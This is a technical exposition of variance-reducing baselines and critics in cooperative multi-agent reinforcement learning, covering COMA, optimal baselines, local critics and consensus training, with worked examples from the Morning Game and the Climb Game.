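### The derivation

Fix the state and the teammates' actions, and let $\mathbf{s}_i$ be the agent's score. The variance of the update, summed over all the agent's parameters, is

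$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[(Q - b)^2 \lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\big] - \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{a_i}[Q\, \mathbf{s}_i] \big\rVert^2 .$$

The second term does not contain $b$, because a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The first term expands to

$$b^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2 - 2b\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q \lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[Q^2 \lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\big],$$

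which is a parabola in $b$ with its lowest point at

$$b^*(\mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[Q(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\, \lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\big]} .$$

The optimal baseline $b^*$ is an average of the joint critic's values, with each action weighted by its probability times the squared length of its score $\mathbf{s}_i$. COMA weights the same values by probability alone. Using any other baseline $b$ instead of $b^*$ increases the variance by exactly $(b - b^*)^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2$.

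The score is multiplied by the difference between an action's value and the baseline, so a large difference adds the most variance at actions whose scores have large norms. These are usually the rare actions, so the optimal baseline stays close to their values. Ben-Gal and Tong trace the formula for a single policy to a 2001 paper by Weaver and Tao. In the team version, the baseline can also depend on the teammates' actions.

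The formula minimises the variance of the update at one time step. It does not necessarily minimise the variance of a whole episode's update, because updates at different steps are correlated and the baseline affects that correlation.

### With two actions the weights swap

In the Morning Game, cereal has probability $p$ and score $1-p$, while pickles have probability $1-p$ and score $-p$. The weights are proportional to $p(1-p)^2$ for cereal and $(1-p)p^2$ for pickles, which normalize to $1-p$ and $p$, so each food is weighted by the other's probability. With $p = 0.9$, the optimal baseline is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.3$ when agent 2 pours milk, and $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ when agent 2 pours vodka.

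| Breakfast | Probability | Payoff | Counterfactual baseline | Update | Optimal baseline | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal, milk | 0.45 | 3 | 2.7 | +0.03 | 0.3 | +0.27 |
| pickles, milk | 0.05 | 0 | 2.7 | +2.43 | 0.3 | +0.27 |
| cereal, vodka | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| pickles, vodka | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |

With the optimal baseline, the update no longer depends on the food, because both foods produce the update $p(1-p)(Q_{\text{cereal}} - Q_{\text{pickles}})$. The same holds for any two actions. The variance is now 0.032, all from agent 2's drink. The swap changes nothing under a uniform policy, so the counterfactual baseline already removed all of agent 1's own noise when both foods were equally likely.

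### Using only the output layer

A neural network's score has one component per parameter, around 10,000 by Kuba and colleagues' estimate. Computing the baseline requires the length of this vector for every action the agent might have taken, at every step, and each length takes a separate gradient computation.

The chain rule leads to a method that needs less computation. A policy network's last layer produces a short vector $\psi$, such as one logit per action, and the action's probability depends on the parameters only through $\psi$. The score is therefore the gradient of $\log \pi_i$ with respect to $\psi$, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every action. Kuba and colleagues drop the matrix and minimise the variance of the gradient with respect to $\psi$, which has only about ten components in many tasks.

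When a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the gradient with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 at the chosen action and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities $\pi$. Its squared length is $1 + \lVert\pi\rVert^2 - 2\pi(a)$, where $\lVert\pi\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. The weights are then

$$x(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\big(1 + \lVert\pi\rVert^2 - 2\pi(a)\big)}{1 - \lVert\pi\rVert^2} .$$

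An action's weight exceeds its probability when that probability is below $\lVert\pi\rVert^2$. The program already has the probabilities and the critic's values, so the baseline takes a few lines of code and no extra gradients.

The shortcut is exact with two actions, because both scores lie along the same line. With more actions it can be inexact, because a network's parameters may affect some combinations of logits more strongly than others.

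For continuous actions, the program draws many actions from the policy (1,000 in the experiments) and weights their values in the same way. In the earlier example of a Gaussian policy with a quadratic critic, if the mean $\mu$ is the only learned parameter, the squared score is proportional to $(a-\mu)^2$, so actions far from the mean get the most weight. The optimal baseline is $c_0 + c_1\mu + c_2(\mu^2 + 3\sigma^2)$, which differs from the counterfactual baseline only in having $3\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

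### An example with three actions

Kuba and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has three actions and teammates whose actions stay fixed. The agent nearly always picks an action worth 2 and rarely tries one worth 100.

| Action | Probability | Value | Squared score length | Optimal weight | Value minus counterfactual baseline | Value minus optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
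| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.46 | 0.43 | +88.3 | +56.3 |

The counterfactual baseline is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11.7$. The optimal baseline is about 43.7, because the two rare actions have 86% of the weight. The optimal baseline makes the update smaller when the agent takes action 3 and larger when it takes its usual action, but the larger update adds little variance because the usual action's score vector is short.

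The paper reports a variance of 1,321 without a baseline, 1,015 with the counterfactual baseline and 673 with the optimal one. The counterfactual figure should be 1,020, because one entry in the published calculation is 2.3 and should be 7.3. The 673 that remains with the optimal baseline is the agent's own noise. The scores of the three actions point in different directions, so no single baseline value can make all the updates equal.

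### Tests in StarCraft and on simulated robots

Kuba and colleagues first replaced COMA's baseline with the optimal one on three easy StarCraft maps. They used easy maps because COMA performs badly on the hard ones. With the optimal baseline, the gradients varied less, training was steadier, and the teams earned higher rewards.

They then tested the baseline in a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The tasks were four harder StarCraft maps and four from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which each agent controls part of a simulated robot. On the map with three stalkers against five zealots, the win rate rose from zero to 90%. Results also improved on most of the robots, most of all on the six-agent HalfCheetah. Kuba and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the gradient's length, given here in hundredths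 with standard errors over five runs:

| Task | Learning agents | Without optimal baseline | With optimal baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers vs 5 zealots | 3 | 6.67 ± 0.35 | 2.20 ± 0.17 | 67% |
| 5 marines vs 6 marines | 5 | 2.17 ± 0.07 | 1.50 ± 0.02 | 31% |
| 6 hydralisks vs 8 zealots | 6 | 2.54 ± 0.09 | 2.33 ± 0.03 | 8% |
| 27 marines vs 30 marines | 27 | 19.62 ± 6.90 | 11.55 ± 4.80 | 41% |
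| HalfCheetah | 6 | 33.65 ± 2.04 | 30.64 ± 0.50 | 9% |
| Hopper | 3 | 82.45 ± 2.79 | 79.67 ± 3.79 | 3% |
| Swimmer | 2 | 73.54 ± 11.98 | 66.72 ± 3.67 | 9% |
| Walker | 2 | 405.66 ± 18.34 | 372.03 ± 10.83 | 8% |

The figure fell on all eight tasks, but the drop is many times its standard error only on the maps with three and five agents. With 27 marines, the drop is smaller than its standard error. Kuba and colleagues conclude that the baseline helps more as teams grow, yet a team of three had the largest reduction and a team of six had one of the smallest. They also report a 40% cut in variance with 27 marines, although the table gives standard deviations. The length of the gradient is an indirect measure of noise because it also changes as the policy learns.

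Only the tests on the three easy maps compare the optimal baseline directly with COMA's counterfactual baseline. The PPO tests compare it with the state value instead. Neither version of PPO used generalised advantage estimation, PPO's usual way of combining rewards over several steps, so the state-value version's win rate of zero may be partly due to its absence.

### When a better baseline loses

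The derivation assumes exact values. Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis also covers signals with errors. They write an agent's signal as $X = \bar g - \beta + \zeta$, where $\bar g$ is the expected reward given every agent's action and $\beta$ is a baseline that ignores the agent's own action. The term $\zeta$ is random error that averages to zero once all the actions are fixed. The variance of the update is then

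$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big[(\bar g - b^*)\,\mathbf{s}_i\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2 (\beta - b^*)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2 \zeta^2\big]}_{\text{estimation noise}} .$$

In the Morning Game the actions determine the payoff, so exact baselines have no estimation noise. With cereal at 90% and milk at 50%, the split is:

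| Baseline | With milk | With vodka | Irreducible | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| State value | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Counterfactual | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.288 | 0.320 |
| Optimal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

The counterfactual baseline does worst here because it stays close to the value of the common food, while the rare food has the longer score vector. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this baseline is optimal only when, given the teammates' actions, the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score vector.

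Even when a baseline has no mismatch, estimation noise can outweigh the variance it removes. If the estimate of the optimal baseline had an independent random error with standard deviation 0.7, the error would add about 0.044 to the variance, more than the 0.041 by which the exact baseline reduces it. A formula that divides by small probabilities can add far more variance. In one of Ben-Gal and Tong's tests on language models, the exact signal had 0.37 times the mean squared update of the shared reward, while an estimate with the same baseline had 15.4 times as much after training.

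A fixed error in the critic adds to the mismatch instead, and the optimal baseline is more sensitive to it than COMA's because it gives the most weight to rare actions, for which the critic has the least data. Suppose the critic in the three-action example values action 3 at 200 instead of 100, and the program subtracts the baseline from the true value. The optimal formula then gives a baseline of about 87, and COMA's gives about 22. Variance is still lowest at a baseline of 43.7, and COMA's is closer to that, so it has less variance.

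### Averaging over a group of agents

The counterfactual baseline averages over one agent's actions, and the state value averages over all agents' actions. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also average over the actions of groups between these sizes. In their motivating example, a warehouse robot carries a fridge with two other robots and also carries a backpack alone. They assign the fridge reward to level 3 and the backpack reward to level 1, according to how many agents each task needs.

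For any group $\mathcal{G}$ that includes agent $i$, the baseline averages the joint value over the group's policies and holds everyone else's actions fixed:

$$b_{\mathcal{G}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{G}} \sim \pi_{\mathcal{G}}}\big[ Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{\mathcal{G}}, \mathbf{a}_{-\mathcal{G}}) \big] .$$

The resulting advantage measures how much better the group's joint choice was than its average choice. The method, MACA, mixes three such baselines: one for the agent alone, one for the whole team, and one for the agent and the teammates most strongly correlated with it. It identifies those teammates from the critic's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network relates each agent's observation to the others. MACA learns the mixture weights during training; they are positive, add up to one and depend on the state. All three baselines average over the agent's own action,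 so the mixture adds no bias.

The Morning Game has only two agents, so the mixture combines only the counterfactual baseline and the state value. When both policies are uniform, the counterfactual baseline alone gives the least variance, 0.25. With cereal at 90%, the state value alone gives the least variance of any mixture, 0.098. Adaptive weights are therefore useful, though no mixture reaches the optimal baseline's variance of 0.032.

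Zhao and Xie report that MACA outperformed earlier methods on two sets of StarCraft tasks, with larger gains on the more complex ones. MACA also has its own attention-based critic, so those comparisons do not isolate the effect of the baseline. In their ablation tests, which are more direct evidence, all three levels contributed to performance.

They consider the minimum-variance baseline usually infeasible to compute in complex tasks, and they also give a reason not to want it. For the agent's own counterfactual baseline, the difference from the optimal one is

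$$b_i - b^* = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(Q, \lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{s}_i \rVert^2} .$$

As an agent learns, its good actions become more probable and their score vectors become shorter. The covariance is then negative, so the counterfactual baseline is higher than the optimal one. Zhao and Xie think this higher, "optimistic" baseline helps learning, even though the gap increases the variance.

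### Less variance can mean slower learning

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that a learner using the exact minimum-variance baseline can approach the best policy more slowly and less stably than one using an ordinary value baseline. The result comes from a bandit, a one-step task in which a policy picks one of several options with fixed rewards. Both baselines give the same expected update at any given policy, but each actual update depends on the option the learner happened to sample, and it changes what the learner samples next.

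An option gains probability when its reward is above the baseline and loses probability when it is below. Liu and colleagues prove that with an exact value baseline and any fixed learning rate, every update after some point raises the probability of the best option. Without a baseline, the learner still converges to the best option, but if any other option has a positive reward, updates that lower the best option's probability recur forever.

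A low-variance baseline can set the bar too low. Suppose agent 2 always pours milk and agent 1 can also choose toast, which pays 2.5. Agent 1 picks cereal 90% of the time and toast and pickles 5% each. The value baseline is 2.825, while the optimal baseline, which depends mostly on the two rare foods, is 1.378. With a learning rate of 1, the logit of cereal changes as follows:

| Food sampled | Probability | Value baseline | Optimal baseline |
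|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | 0.90 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| toast | 0.05 | +0.29 | −1.01 |
| pickles | 0.05 | +2.54 | +1.24 |
| **Average** | | **+0.16** | **+0.16** |

The optimal baseline cuts the total variance over the three logits from 0.65 to 0.26. But the reward for toast is above this baseline of 1.378, so sampling toast once raises its probability and lowers that of cereal from 0.90 to 0.63. With the value baseline, the same sample raises the probability of cereal to 0.93. The value baseline has more variance mainly because it produces a large step, in the right direction, when pickles is sampled.

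This matters less with small learning rates, because many updates average out before the policy moves far. The standard argument for low variance concerns a single update. Ben-Gal and Tong give a condition under which an unbiased update improves the expected reward on average, and the condition permits a larger learning rate when the mean squared update is smaller. That guarantee is compatible with the gains in StarCraft, but it does not determine which baseline reaches a good policy first.

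Liu and colleagues studied a single policy with exact baselines, not a team, but their main setting has a parallel in teams. They train one policy in several environments and compare a baseline that depends on the current environment with one that averages over all of them. For agent 1, agent 2's drink corresponds to the environment, so the first baseline corresponds to COMA's and the second to the state value. Liu and colleagues prove that with the first baseline, every update eventually helps, provided the same option is best in every environment. The theorem does not apply to the Morning Game, where cereal is best only with milk. It is more relevant to teams whose members affect how much an action is worth but not which action is best.

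## Critics that learn the value of one agent's own actions

The counterfactual and optimal baselines both start from a joint critic, which can learn only from a record of every agent's actions. A local critic learns the value of one agent's actions from that agent's own experience and the shared reward, so each agent can train one by itself.

### Independent actor-critic

The simplest method with local critics is independent actor-critic. Each agent $i$ keeps an estimate $\hat Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ and corrects it after every step:

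$$\hat Q_i(h_i, a_i) \leftarrow \hat Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \hat Q_i(h_i', a_i') - \hat Q_i(h_i, a_i) \,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h_i'$ and $a_i'$ are the agent's next history and action. The reward $r$ belongs to the whole team, so the teammates' actions affect the target even though the critic never receives them as inputs.

In the Morning Game, suppose agent 1's estimate for cereal starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the first three breakfasts with cereal give rewards of 3, 0 and 3. The estimate goes to 0.3, then 0.27, then 0.543. If agent 2 keeps pouring milk half the time, the estimate rises towards 1.5 and then fluctuates around it.

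The actor multiplies its score by the local advantage,

$$\hat Q_i(h_i, a_i) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, \hat Q_i(h_i, b).$$

Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with this method and with a variant whose critic learns only the value of the agent's history. Lyu and colleagues leave the subtracted average out of independent actor-critic, which does not change the expected gradient.

The subtracted average and COMA's baseline both average a critic's values over the agent's own policy. But the local critic has already averaged over the teammates' actions, so its baseline does not depend on what they just did. With uniform policies, agent 1's local baseline is always 1. Its counterfactual baseline is 1.5 if its teammate chose milk and 0.5 if vodka, which also average 1.

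The two methods can therefore give different advantages for the same breakfast. When agent 1 chooses cereal and agent 2 chooses vodka, agent 1's counterfactual advantage is −0.5, but its local advantage is +0.5 because cereal is the better food on average with this partner. Agent 2's counterfactual advantage is −1.5, and its local advantage is −0.5.

The baselines also respond differently when a teammate learns. If agent 2 starts pouring milk 80% of the time, agent 1's counterfactual baselines stay at 1.5 and 0.5, because the payoffs of the four breakfasts are the same. But the correct local values move from 1.5 to 2.4 for cereal and from 0.5 to 0.2 for pickles, which raises the local baseline from 1 to 1.3. A local critic has to relearn its values whenever a teammate changes its policy, even in a one-step game.

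### Why both critics give the same expected gradient

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proved that after enough training under fixed policies, a local critic's value equals the joint critic's value averaged over everything the agent doesn't know:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \,\big].$$

The average runs over the teammates' histories and actions, weighted by how likely they are given the agent's own history.

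The proof first shows that each critic can converge to only one set of values. On average, an update moves the critic's estimate towards a target, which is the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times its own estimate one step later. If two critics start with different values and every value in both is replaced by its target, the rewards are identical and cancel in the difference, so the largest gap between the critics becomes at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gap of 10 becomes at most 9, then 8.1, and so on towards zero. Repeating the replacement therefore leads from any starting point to the same values, called the fixed point.

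The joint critic's fixed point is the expected return of the joint action. For the local critic, Lyu and colleagues guess that the fixed point is the average of the joint values, and they check this by substituting it into the update. The immediate reward, averaged over what the teammates might have seen and done, is the reward the local critic expects. The next-step term also matches, because averaging first over what the agent will know at the next step and then over what it knows now gives the same result as averaging once. The update therefore leaves the guess unchanged, and since there is only one fixed point, the guess is correct.

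The equality of the gradients then takes one line. Agent $i$'s score $\mathbf{s}_i$ depends only on its own history and action, so it is a constant inside the inner average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \mathbf{s}_i \big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathbb{E}\big[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \big]\, \mathbf{s}_i \Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[ Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \mathbf{s}_i \big].$$

Neither baseline changes the expected gradient, so the local advantage and the counterfactual advantage agree on average too, though their variances differ.

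The theorem assumes that the policies stay fixed while the critics learn, that the agents keep visiting every combination of history and action, and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In practice, agents keep changing their policies, and Lyu and colleagues call the assumption of converged critics unrealistic. The local critics' values may then be outdated, which can bias the gradient.

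#### Why the length of the history matters

The 2021 proof also cuts every history to a fixed number of recent steps, so that the histories settle into a stable distribution. But the proof does not account for the fact that a shortened history can omit an action that affects a later reward. Suppose agent 1 presses one of two buttons, one of which lights a lamp that only agent 2 can see. Much later, the team receives a reward of 1 if the lamp is lit. By then, agent 1's shortened history no longer includes the button press.

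A joint critic receives agent 2's observations of the lamp, so it can assign the right button a higher value. Agent 1's critic learns each value from its own estimate for the next history. Once the press has dropped out of agent 1's history, the histories that follow either button are identical and have the same value. The updates pass that value back to both buttons, so agent 1's expected gradient is zero. The two critics' values differ even after both have converged.

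The 2024 version by Lyu and colleagues keeps complete histories, which removes the problem. A complete history contains every earlier one, so the agent never forgets what it did, and averaging in two stages is valid. A complete history also determines the time step at which it occurs, so the proof no longer depends on a stable distribution. In practice, a recurrent network with limited memory is between the two versions. Training the local critic on full returns instead of its own estimates at the next step would also give the right values in the lamp example.

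### The Climb Game

A joint critic can store the value of the best joint action, and many researchers expected this to help agents cooperate. If the expected gradient is the same as with local critics, it cannot help in that way. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the point with the Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and the team receives:

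| | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 1: action 2 | Agent 1: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: action 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents choose action 1. But if agent 2 chooses uniformly, action 1 is worth $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$ to agent 1, and action 2 is worth about −7.7. Action 3, which never gives a negative reward, is worth $(0 + 6 + 5)/3 \approx 3.7$. The corresponding values for agent 2 are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore shift towards action 3, and each shift makes action 1 worth less to the other agent than it would be if its partner chose action 1.

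Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium. Action 1 is valuable only if the partner also chooses it often, and neither agent has a reason to start choosing it. If agent 2 divides its remaining probability evenly between the other two actions, it must choose action 1 about 65% of the time before action 1 is better for agent 1 than action 3. If agent 2 never chooses action 2, that threshold drops to about 31%.

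A joint critic learns quickly that the pair of first actions is worth 11. But agent 1's actor uses that value only when agent 2 happens to choose action 1 as well. COMA's baseline leaves the same problem, as its advantages for agent 1 under uniform policies show:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 chose 1 | Agent 2 chose 2 | Agent 2 chose 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17.3 | −24.3 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
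| 2 | −23.7 | +12.7 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +11.7 | +3.3 | +7.1 |

When agent 2 chooses action 1, agent 1's counterfactual advantage correctly favours action 1 by a wide margin. But agent 1 cannot see agent 2's choice in advance, so its policy follows the last column, which is the local advantage. A different baseline would change the entries in the middle of the table without changing the expected update. It could make learning steadier, but the agents would still move away from 11.

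In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that agents with either kind of critic settled on action 3, earning 5. A central controller, which chooses both actions together, always reached 11. They call the pair of third actions a local optimum, which is not quite right, because with agent 1 at action 3, agent 2 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to action 2, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. An exact gradient would eventually lead the team to 7. Once both agents favour action 3, however, they rarely try action 2, so their updates push only weakly towards it. Even at 7 the team would be stuck, since either agent would bring the reward down to −30 by switching to action 1 alone.

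In Move Box, two agents must carry a box together to a near goal worth 10 or a far goal worth 100. Agents trained with either local critics or joint history-based critics settled for the near goal. In the 2024 experiments of Lyu and colleagues, agents whose critic received only the true state reached the far goal, possibly helped by the bias that such a critic can introduce into the gradient.

#### Changing the objective

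Another approach is to change what the agents maximise. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, study a game much like the Morning Game, with rewards of 2 and 1 for the two matching pairs. Gradients lead to the worse pair once both agents choose the better action less than a third of the time. To prevent this, they add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. They prove that if the bonus is large enough and every action keeps some minimum probability, the agents approach the policies that maximise reward plus bonus, up to errors in the critic.

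The entropy bonus works well in the Morning Game, where any weight above 1 leaves only one optimum. Just above that weight, the agents choose cereal and milk about 94% of the time each and earn about 2.66 on average, wherever they start. In the Climb Game, a weight above 19.5 rules out every trap, though a smaller one may too. At a weight of 20, the single optimum is close to uniform, with action 3 the most likely choice, and the team loses about 1.6 per round, when it could earn 5 by always playing safe. The theorem guarantees the best result for the objective with the bonus, which can be a poor result for the original objective. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus a remedy but not a universal fix.

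### Training over a network

Independent actor-critic needs no central computer, but every agent must receive the team's reward. In a power grid or a group of sensors, each agent may receive only its own reward, while the designers want a high average reward across all agents. The agents can then exchange messages over a communication network, each only with its neighbours.

The Morning Game shows how learning can fail when agents don't exchange messages. Suppose cereal with milk gives agent 1 a private reward of 6 and agent 2 nothing, while pickles with vodka give agent 2 a reward of 2 and agent 1 nothing. The average rewards across the two agents are still 3 and 1. If each agent learns from its own reward alone, agent 1 moves towards cereal and agent 2 towards vodka, so they end up with cereal and vodka, which gives neither of them any reward.

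#### Agreeing on a critic

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, solve this by having the agents agree on a critic. Every agent observes the global state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. Each keeps a copy of a critic for the agents' average reward. It updates this copy using its own reward, then replaces the copy's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters.

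Suppose both agents start with a value of 0 for cereal with milk and a learning rate of 0.1. After one such breakfast, agent 1's value is 0.6 and agent 2's is 0. The agents then average their values without sharing their rewards directly. Both values become 0.3, which is what a central critic would have learned from the average reward of 3.

In a larger network, information takes several rounds to spread. For example, three agents in a line might hold the values 9, 0 and 0. If the agents at the ends put a weight of ⅔ on their own value and the middle agent weights all three values equally, the values become 6, 3 and 0 after one round, then 5, 3 and 1. They approach 3, and each round after the first shrinks the remaining gap by a third. The average stays at 3 because the weights are doubly stochastic, which means that the weights each agent applies add up to one, and so do the weights applied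 to each agent's value, including its own.

This procedure is usually called *consensus*. It suits linear critics, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, because averaging their parameters also averages their predictions. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always do this. Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved convergence only for linear critics, although they also ran simulations with nonlinear ones.

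According to *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), their first algorithm learns an action value and multiplies the score by a "local advantage". This is the same as the counterfactual advantage. Each agent knows what the others did, so it can keep their actions fixed and average its copy of the critic over its own actions. Agents can therefore compute COMA's baseline without a central computer, as long as they can all see each other's actions.

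The 2018 paper also notes that agents with identical rewards can estimate the value function without exchanging information. In the usual cooperative task, where the team shares one reward, consensus is therefore useful mainly for pooling experience or making up for what individual agents cannot observe.

#### Sending less

Actions can be as sensitive as rewards, so in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) each agent sees the global state but only its own actions. Agents send their neighbours their critic parameters and noisy versions of their rewards. Several rounds of averaging give each agent an estimate of the team's average reward, which replaces its own reward in the temporal-difference error that multiplies its score. Large batches average out the added noise and reduce the number of messages. To bring the expected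 squared length of the gradient below $\epsilon$, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ samples and $\epsilon^{-1}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ rounds of communication.

The method offers only limited privacy, because each agent multiplies its reward by one plus a random number before sending it, so a reward of zero is still sent as zero. The gradient is also noisier than it could be, because the baseline is the value of the state, which does not remove the separate effect of the teammates' actions.

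In the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, each agent's policy uses only its own local state, and its critic uses the states and actions of agents within $k$ links. This makes sense when an agent's influence fades with distance. If that influence is multiplied by $\rho$ with each link, ignoring agents more than $k$ links away causes an error proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, increasing $k$ from 1 to 3 cuts the error to a quarter.

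A wider view helps a critic only if it has enough features to use the extra information. Zhang and colleagues simulated maintenance units arranged in lines and grids, where each unit decides whether to carry out a repair. With 16 features per critic, agents in a line each earned a reward of 0.676 when they saw one link away, but only 0.392 when they saw three links away. The wider view did as well as the narrow one when critics had 32 features in lines and 64 in grids.

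The methods differ in what an agent must know and send while it trains:

| Method | Agent observes | Agent sends | Multiplier of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic | own history and action, shared reward | nothing | local advantage |
| Zhang and colleagues (2018), first algorithm | state, all actions, own reward | critic parameters | counterfactual advantage |
| Chen and colleagues | state, own action, own reward | critic parameters, noisy rewards | temporal-difference error |
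| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | nearby states and actions, own reward | its critic's current value | sum of nearby critics' values |

*Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025) applies consensus to devices that share a communication channel and proves a convergence rate for the critic. Its method exchanges fewer parameters than centralised training. *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025) shows that agents' critics still converge to a common value when the agents cannot observe the state and have to estimate it. This value stays close to what they would learn with full observation, provided the state changes slowly.

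This all depends on agents sending honest messages. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) recount an earlier finding that one self-interested agent can mislead a whole network into maximising that agent's objective. In their remedy, agents discard extreme values before averaging, which works if each honest agent has only a limited number of bad neighbours and the network is well enough connected.

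#### How far the guarantees go

Consensus gives the agents a critic for the right objective, but they still follow that objective's gradient and can get stuck at poor joint policies, as in the Climb Game. Without an entropy bonus, the 2026 guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small, up to errors from the critic's features and its limited view.

A small gradient can mean very little when agents have limited information. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right without seeing the state, which is left, middle or right. The team earns 1 whenever the state is left or right. When the state is on one side, choosing that side keeps it there and choosing the other side moves it to the middle. From the middle, the state moves to the side the agent chooses.

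If the agent chooses each side half the time, the state is in the middle a third of the time and the average reward is ⅔. The advantage of choosing left is +⅓ when the state is left and −⅓ when it is right. The agent cannot tell these states apart, so the two advantages cancel and the gradient is zero. Yet choosing left a quarter of the time would raise the average reward to 10/13, or about 0.77. An exact value function would not help, because the policy cannot depend on the hidden state. This is less of a problem in practice, because choosing evenly is the worst possible policy here and any small random change makes the gradient point towards a better one.

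### Why a counterfactual baseline needs more information

To compute a counterfactual baseline, an agent must know what its teammates did and have a critic that distinguishes between their actions. Its own experience cannot replace this, however much of it there is. Compare the Morning Game with an altered version in which pickles pay 1 with milk instead of with vodka:

| | Morning Game | Altered game |
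|---|---|---|
| Cereal, milk | 3 | 3 |
| Cereal, vodka | 0 | 0 |
| Pickles, milk | 0 | 1 |
| Pickles, vodka | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1's counterfactual baseline with milk | 1.5 | 2 |
| Agent 1's counterfactual baseline with vodka | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 1's local baseline | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that agent 2 chooses uniformly and agent 1 observes only its food and the payoff. In both games, cereal yields 3 half the time, pickles yield 1 half the time, and each yields 0 otherwise. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the games, so it cannot determine whether the right baseline with milk is 1.5 or 2. The local baseline is the same in both games, and so is agent 1's true gradient of 0.25.

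Teammates' actions are easy to get in a simulator, where one program records them all. Without a central program, every agent has to be told every teammate's action at every step, and in a network where agents communicate only with their neighbours, this information has to be relayed from agent to agent. If the agents also observe different things, a joint critic based on histories needs their observations as well. A local critic's inputs stay the same however many agents join the team.

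## Training a local critic with the help of a joint critic

A team trained in a simulator can have both a joint critic and local critics. The joint critic learns from steadier targets, and the local advantage gives a less noisy update, so several methods try to estimate the local advantage from the joint critic. The most direct way is to average COMA's advantage over the actions the teammates might have taken.

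### Averaging over the teammates' actions

Xiao and colleagues call this average the expected counterfactual advantage. Let $x$ be whatever the joint critic receives besides the actions, such as the true state or the joint history. Because the agents choose independently, the two averages can be taken in either order:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[A_i(x, \mathbf{a})\big] = Q_i(x, a_i) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q_i(x, b), \qquad Q_i(x, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[Q(x, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big].$$

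The right-hand side is the local advantage, for a critic that sees $x$ and one agent's action.

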